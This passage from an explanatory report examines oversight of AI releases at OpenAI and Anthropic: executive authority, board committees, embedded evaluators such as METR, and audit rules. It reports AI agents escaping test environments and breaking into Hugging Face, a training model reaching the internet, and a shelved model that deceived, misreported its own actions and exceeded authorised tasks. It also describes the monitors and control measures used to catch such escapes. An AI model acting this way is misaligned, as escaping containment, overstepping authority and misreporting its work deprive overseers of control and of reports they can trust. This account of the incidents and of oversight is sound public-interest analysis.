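The chief executive is the single owner at OpenAI. No number of Safety Advisory Group members can block a release, so the group is not a reviewer quorum. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms, and the chair settles any decision the group has to make. Leadership may also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

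OpenAI is stricter about changes to its computer systems than about model releases, which the chief executive can approve without anyone else's consent. For High models, the framework calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, also lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

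The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

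### The board committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee was much weaker at first. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) reports that Altman was one of its four original members and it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

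The committee's strongest power is to require extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. This power comes from agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. Both officials supervise charities, and OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and receive its information. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

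OpenAI's internal rules do not yet reflect the agreements. The Preparedness Framework, which is six months older, lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. An employee who relied on the older document would underestimate the committee's power.

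The committee is more independent than the Safety Advisory Group because management does not appoint it, but it still has close ties to the company. When the restructuring took effect, Altman sat on the Foundation's board, which chooses the committee, and every committee member except Kolter was also a company director.

The committee's dependence on management for information may matter more. As an invented example, suppose that 100 proposed releases are unsafe, the Safety Advisory Group recognises 90 of them, and the chief executive overrules it on 18 of those. Then 28 unsafe releases go ahead. If the committee reads the group's objections and halts half of the 18, 19 still go ahead. The committee has little chance of catching the 10 that the group missed if it relies on the same reports. This is the same shared error that made extra reviewers nearly useless in the earlier formula.

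### Changes since the summer of 2026

OpenAI has reorganised the staff who prepare those reports. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, the safety leader Johannes Heidecke left, Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him, and the safety department moved under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in design and launch decisions. It may well do so, but the people who assess a model now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research.

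In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The change may have been smaller than the dispute made it seem. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and consolidated its governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

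OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, is OpenAI's fullest later account and describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development and use. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the resulting decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, which leaves the group's role at management's discretion, as before.

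### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a Deployment Safety Board with representatives from both companies. Releases of powerful models were supposed to require the board's approval. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the test.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model without the safety board's prior review, and said the board had approved the tests later.

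No software kept the model from running until the safety board voted. Microsoft had the model and a search engine to run it in, so the approval rule worked only if Microsoft chose to ask. Manheim and Homewood argue that preventive oversight needs a control to act through, and the board had none. The later approval does little to fix this, because nobody has claimed that the search engine test was an emergency that couldn't wait for a vote.

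The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the missing approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Hagey also writes that Altman had told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the records and found approval for only one. The Preparedness Framework gives the Deployment Safety Board no role.

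### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It was entitled to do this because a nonprofit board controlled the business, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote. But the board could not run the company without staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them.

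Altman was back within five days. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reports that OpenAI also reinstated its president, Greg Brockman, and remade the board. It adds that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who had taken part in the dismissal, later said he regretted it. Of the four directors who had voted Altman out, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The directors could appoint and remove the chief executive, the most far-reaching of the powers at the refund company, but they could not make Altman's removal last. They had probably weakened their position by explaining so little to employees. Some staff might have hesitated before signing if the directors had been able to show them a specific record of what Altman had withheld.

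WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the crisis for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. No particular release was in dispute either, so the crisis is only limited evidence about the Safety and Security Committee. Employees would have to accept far less if the committee delayed a model by a month than if the board removed their chief executive, so the committee's power should be easier to use. But if a chief executive ignored the committee, the directors' last resort would still be dismissal, which was reversed within days when the board tried it in 2023.

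### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It examined each type of work separately before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and that it would slow the model's development. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning,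 a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns, and notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to stopping development at the Critical threshold. The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 18 August, a significant share of the work on Astra remained paused, but some training and testing continued under new security rules. Whether OpenAI fully kept its commitment depends on whether those rules count as the required standard. If they don't, all of the work should have stopped until OpenAI had set out a full standard. Management wrote the rules, decided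 which work met them and had the final say on what the commitment meant.

The available evidence suggests that the pause came from management. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman's public explanation that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. The company's announcement names neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee, though either may have been involved privately. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, and set out the safeguards required for its release.

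Below the level of these decisions, OpenAI has given several teams the power to stop research. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A two-of-three approval rule has a similar effect, but OpenAI's teams don't need a vote to pause the work.

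The arrangement was tested in practice on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in the network's address system and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since described a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

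These are OpenAI's own figures, and the model got out before anyone intervened. The company also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay can't show whether tired staff would have acted on the alert, but it suggests they would have had plenty of time.

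### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026).

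Jain, by then head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit for deception or for exceeding instructions, so Jain and other managers probably decided where the bar lay. It is unclear who made the final decision, though under the framework it would have been Altman or a delegate. There is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee ordered it or that anyone outside management had a binding say.

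Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If OpenAI's managers had wanted to launch, the same evidence might have led to a release with a warning.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

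Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR reporting. OpenAI had let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

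OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

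Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post, which also says he believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to third-party safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that remaining staff would think they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

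These accounts are compatible on one point, since contact with METR could have involved sensitive information, but they conflict on whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI has not published its evidence, citing the privacy of employment matters, and the three can't prove it has none. The Safety and Security Committee could demand the investigation's findings from management. It has good reason to, because the three addressed their letter to it, among others, and because it needs staff who are willing to talk. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's directors learned about the Indian test because an employee spoke up in a hallway.

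Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company. METR's experience of working inside Anthropic is better documented.

### How far the record supports trust

Someone who trusts OpenAI's structure can point out that the company paused training and gave up a planned launch even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to a trillion dollars and Anthropic's revenue was reportedly growing faster than its own. Researchers' concerns reached people with the authority to act on them. The board committee also now has a legal power to halt releases, which would have let the directors of 2023 intervene without dismissing anyone.

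Those facts are better evidence that management acted well in 2026 than that the structure around it works. In every known pause, management agreed that stopping was right. A harder test would be a release that the chief executive wants and a reviewer opposes, and the closest examples are discouraging. Microsoft ran its test in India without the required approval, and the board that dismissed Altman failed to keep him out. Neither case involved the present committee, so they are only weak evidence that it would fail, but there is no public case in which it has blocked a release the chief executive wanted.

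Outside evaluators have not provided the missing check on releases. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, could report its findings but had no vote on Astra's release. It had agreed on five business days with the model beforehand but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for such work suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

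OpenAI could make its structure much easier to judge by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation for each major release and whether leadership followed it. The framework already requires OpenAI to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations on capability levels and safeguards.

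## Anthropic: internal decision-makers and evaluators from METR

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were working inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI has pledged to admit evaluators on similar terms. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks without the company's approval, but it can't stop a release. Anthropic's management still decides whether to release a model.

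### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document first published in September 2023, explains how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, chief executive Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board, but they did not need either body's consent. Management appears to have kept this authority. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a structure in which the trust elects most of the board and management runs the company day to day.

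The table is based on the 2024 rules, Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, and press accounts of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale.

| | Powers | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Runs the company; decides on releases with the officer | The board | The board |
| Responsible scaling officer | Oversees the policy; decides on releases with the chief executive | Probably management | Probably management |
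| Board of directors | Supervises management; approves changes to the policy | The trust elects a majority and shareholders elect the rest | The trust or the shareholders, depending on the seat |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors; can request an outside review of a risk report | Trustees elect their successors for one-year terms | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

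The officer is Sam McCandlish, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, so Amodei would find him harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But he has a lot to lose from a delay. The prospectus lists him with about 243 million shares, some possibly as options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the planned price of $70 to $78, they would be worth roughly $17 billion to $19 billion. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens his personal incentive but doesn't remove it.

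Anthropic created the trust to hold the company to its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trustees who objected to a release would have to replace directors and then rely on the new ones to overrule him. The model might already be public by then.

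The trust's control of the board may also be less secure than it sounds, because the trust may be able to choose only three of the seven directors without the founders' agreement. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on this committee.

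On most other matters, the seven co-founders together control the shareholder vote through a single share with 50.1% of the votes, and a majority of them decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Dario Amodei therefore needs three colleagues to vote with him, whereas Musk needs nobody at SpaceX. The seven are not very independent of one another, though, since two are siblings and some have known each other for more than a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

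### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", published goals on which it grades its own progress, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Semafor described the change more narrowly at the time, reporting that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

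Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another co-founder, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company stops and the others carry on. He presented the rewrite as a renewed commitment to safety.

Tech Trenches accepts that logic but objects that the promise disappeared once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, though the blog does not claim that the valuation caused the change. Kaplan may well be right that a lone pause achieves little, but it was already obvious in 2023 that Anthropic might have competitors. His argument is therefore a better reason never to have made the promise than to trust the next one.

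In an earlier case, Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels (tiers of safeguards for increasingly capable models) before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning signs for the fourth level that the original promise covered. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy's main version history did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

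Anthropic didn't have to override its policy in either case, because it had changed the policy first. At the refund company, this would be like the manager raising the cap instead of approving a refund above it. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The two people the policy constrained most could therefore propose loosening it, and the trust could only advise. The power of OpenAI's board committee to halt releases has a firmer basis, because it comes from agreements with two attorneys general that the company can't rewrite alone.

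Even so, a policy that its owner can amend has some value. Because Anthropic publishes each version, critics could see what had changed and ask Kaplan to defend it, though the policy did not prevent the retreat.

### Six evaluators with employee-level access

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. The terms were difficult to negotiate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

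Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, METR's six employees get office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will try to share them when the stakes justify it. The six can't share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

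Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and may get more access once it finishes. Anthropic says it starts newer partners with less access to check whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

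METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. The company may remove only passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. Readers would then know that the two disagree but could not judge who was right.

The team is also very small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. With employee-level access, the six also have as many documents to read as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up. METR can still do useful work by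 choosing a few important questions, but readers could then infer very little from its silence on a subject.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, a very different organisation from METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture received the title in September and that its specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Faculty is to attack Claude in simulations, test its safeguards and assess whether it behaves as Anthropic intends. As of mid-October, the partnership was at an early stage, and Accenture had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

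Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this first phase. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The newsletter *Newsroom Test* lists Accenture among the consultancies in Anthropic's partner network, whose members help other businesses use Claude. Partners earn referral credits for bringing in new customers, according to Channel Dive. If Accenture receives these credits on the usual terms, it profits when Claude sells well.

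A group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Suppose Faculty finds a serious flaw in Claude just before a launch, while Accenture's consultants are selling Claude to a bank. A harsh report could cost Accenture the bank's business as well as its next evaluation contract. Anthropic says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. That would remove the pressure from the evaluation fee but leave the joint business group as it is.

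The arrangement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Clubic, the company wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent and to own none of its shares. Unlike METR, Accenture is a large consultancy and can supply many more than six people. Faculty may also do rigorous work, and it would be unfair to assume otherwise before it reports. But a reader of a favourable report from Accenture would have good reason to want a second opinion.

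METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models and computing credits. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic's credits. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence, pointing out that it and Anthropic both have ties to the same AI safety community.

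### How working relationships affect what METR publishes

METR depends on companies more for access than for money, and it has been frank about the effects. In February and March 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the resulting publication, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it, for example if it disliked how the assessment was going.

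METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR apparently dropped some of these claims partly because they were unflattering, though any careful researcher might have dropped them for being weak.

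METR and Anthropic can work even more closely on evaluations of individual models. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The October terms improve on this, at least on paper, by removing Anthropic's say over the findings, but METR still needs to stay on good terms with the company that gives it access.

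### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic openly. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. In a review published that May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of Anthropic's case relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, offered answers that were too coarse, and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

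METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate an important field, as did the lack of any public report that it had done so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A board member who read only the company's report would therefore have reached the right conclusion from evidence that could easily have misled them.

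Anthropic responded by planning a revised public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the planned changes and notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, including the staff survey. Anthropic's public risk report in August addressed the speed of its research more directly, putting the acceleration in progress at "less than a factor of 2", according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The factor of 2 mattered because one threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy is the point at which AI makes two years of progress possible in one. By the time AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

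The trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR nevertheless published reviews of two sections, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. The misalignment section concerns models that act against their developers' intentions where the consequences could be serious. METR had seen both the private and public versions of the report, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

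METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but readers could not tell from it that the company was almost at its own threshold. Only someone with access to those figures could have pointed this out.

### The November investigation and its redactions

On the same day, METR published a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

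METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic could remove any private information, while METR could describe its access and disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right to warn that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

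McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. That is a serious argument, because such a detailed explanation would be useful to every competitor. But it comes from a co-founder who is also a large shareholder and the officer in charge of the safety policy.

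The redactions also make a reasonable objection hard to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the published test scores fit an acceleration of only about 1.4, because one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run that could have produced a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Outsiders can test Ord's argument, but they can't check the redacted evidence against it.

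These reports don't yet show how well the October terms work. McCandlish wrote that the investigation began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators, whose terms allow only narrow redactions. The difference may be small in practice. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and a redaction category fixed in advance could cover much of what METR needs to cite when it writes about the speed of research.

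On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic had warned in an earlier filing that it might soon reach the threshold, so METR's findings may have influenced the timing or merely coincided with it. According to Rodriguez, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

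### Inspecting without the power to stop

Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before that filing. The terms that CNA and Clubic describe gave METR no power to delay the release, even if it had objected. The release does not show that Anthropic ignored a warning, because METR's reports were about the pace of research and Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold.

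METR does best on information, of the five conditions for meaningful oversight. It has the expertise to understand what it sees, though perhaps too few people, and it is more independent than Accenture. It has no power to stop anything. Suppose METR discovers on a Monday that a safeguard doesn't work, and Anthropic plans to release the model on Thursday. METR can warn the staff and start writing a report, but Anthropic can still release the model on time and publish its reply later.

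The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on enforcement. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change course, whereas METR can only persuade or embarrass Anthropic. Embarrassment can work, especially on a company about to sell shares to the public, but it works less well if the company has redacted the most alarming evidence or if the findings appear after the release.

Giving METR a veto would create other problems. METR's leaders answer to no voters or regulator, and a company would probably show much less to an evaluator that could block its products. METR might also share the blame for every release it allowed, which would make it harder to criticise those releases afterwards.

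Giving METR a right to delay releases would avoid most of this. Anthropic could agree that if METR objected to a release in writing, the model would wait until the board's safety and risk committee had replied in writing. According to KSL, the committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a co-founder. The board could still approve the release, but its members would have to read the objection first and put their names to the decision. The board would also have to adopt the rule in a form management could not suspend, since Anthropic has already removed one commitment to pause.

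## Outside audits: the White House accord, state laws and who pays the auditor

METR's access to Anthropic depends on an agreement between the two, but rules covering several companies began to appear in 2026. Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028, and six companies voluntarily promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors. In both cases the developer still hires its own auditor. A field experiment with polluting factories in India found that auditors hired this way routinely reported false results, but became much more honest when someone else chose and paid them. This remedy would be harder to apply to AI, which has few auditors and little agreement on how to test a model.

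### The four layers of the White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
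2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose one of the controls is an alarm that should sound when a model in a test environment reaches the internet. The internal team tests it by staging a harmless escape, and the alarm sounds. The auditor then stages ten different escapes without warning the people who run the alarm, and it fails to sound for four of them. The directors ask management to fix the alarm and to say when it will be done. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, so the signatories had good reason to include such failures.

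The sequence is familiar from banks and public companies, as National Law Review points out. It works only if the people at each layer check the evidence themselves. If the internal team wrongly concludes that the alarm works, an auditor who only reads the team's results will repeat the mistake, and so will the directors, another case of shared error. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* quotes Bill Wright of Everpure, who wants auditors to see the underlying records, including the training data and what the models did once deployed. Everpure sells data storage, so it would benefit if companies kept more records, but auditors do need them. The signatories did not promise to hand them over.

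### What the accord leaves open

The signatories did not define "independent" or set any qualifications for auditors. Because the third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company could satisfy it with an accounting firm, a nonprofit such as METR, or a consultancy that also sells the company's products. The government neither selects nor approves the auditor, so the company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The company does not have to publish the report.

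The accord also leaves open what happens after a bad finding. If the auditor reports the faulty alarm a week before a launch, the board committee should see that the company repairs it, but the company may launch first. OpenAI's committee could halt the launch, but the accord does not require other companies to give their committees that power. It also does not define what makes a committee independent, which matters most at xAI's parent, SpaceX, where Musk could choose most of the directors.

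Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law. He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it sets the standards for the controls the auditor is to assess. If the committee meets four weeks after the auditor starts, it can confirm that all the layers of oversight exist but will probably have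 little evidence that they work.

A one-page voluntary agreement could hardly have settled everything, and detailed technical rules might soon have been out of date. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). By then, Illinois and California had passed laws on outside audits.

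### Illinois requires a yearly audit

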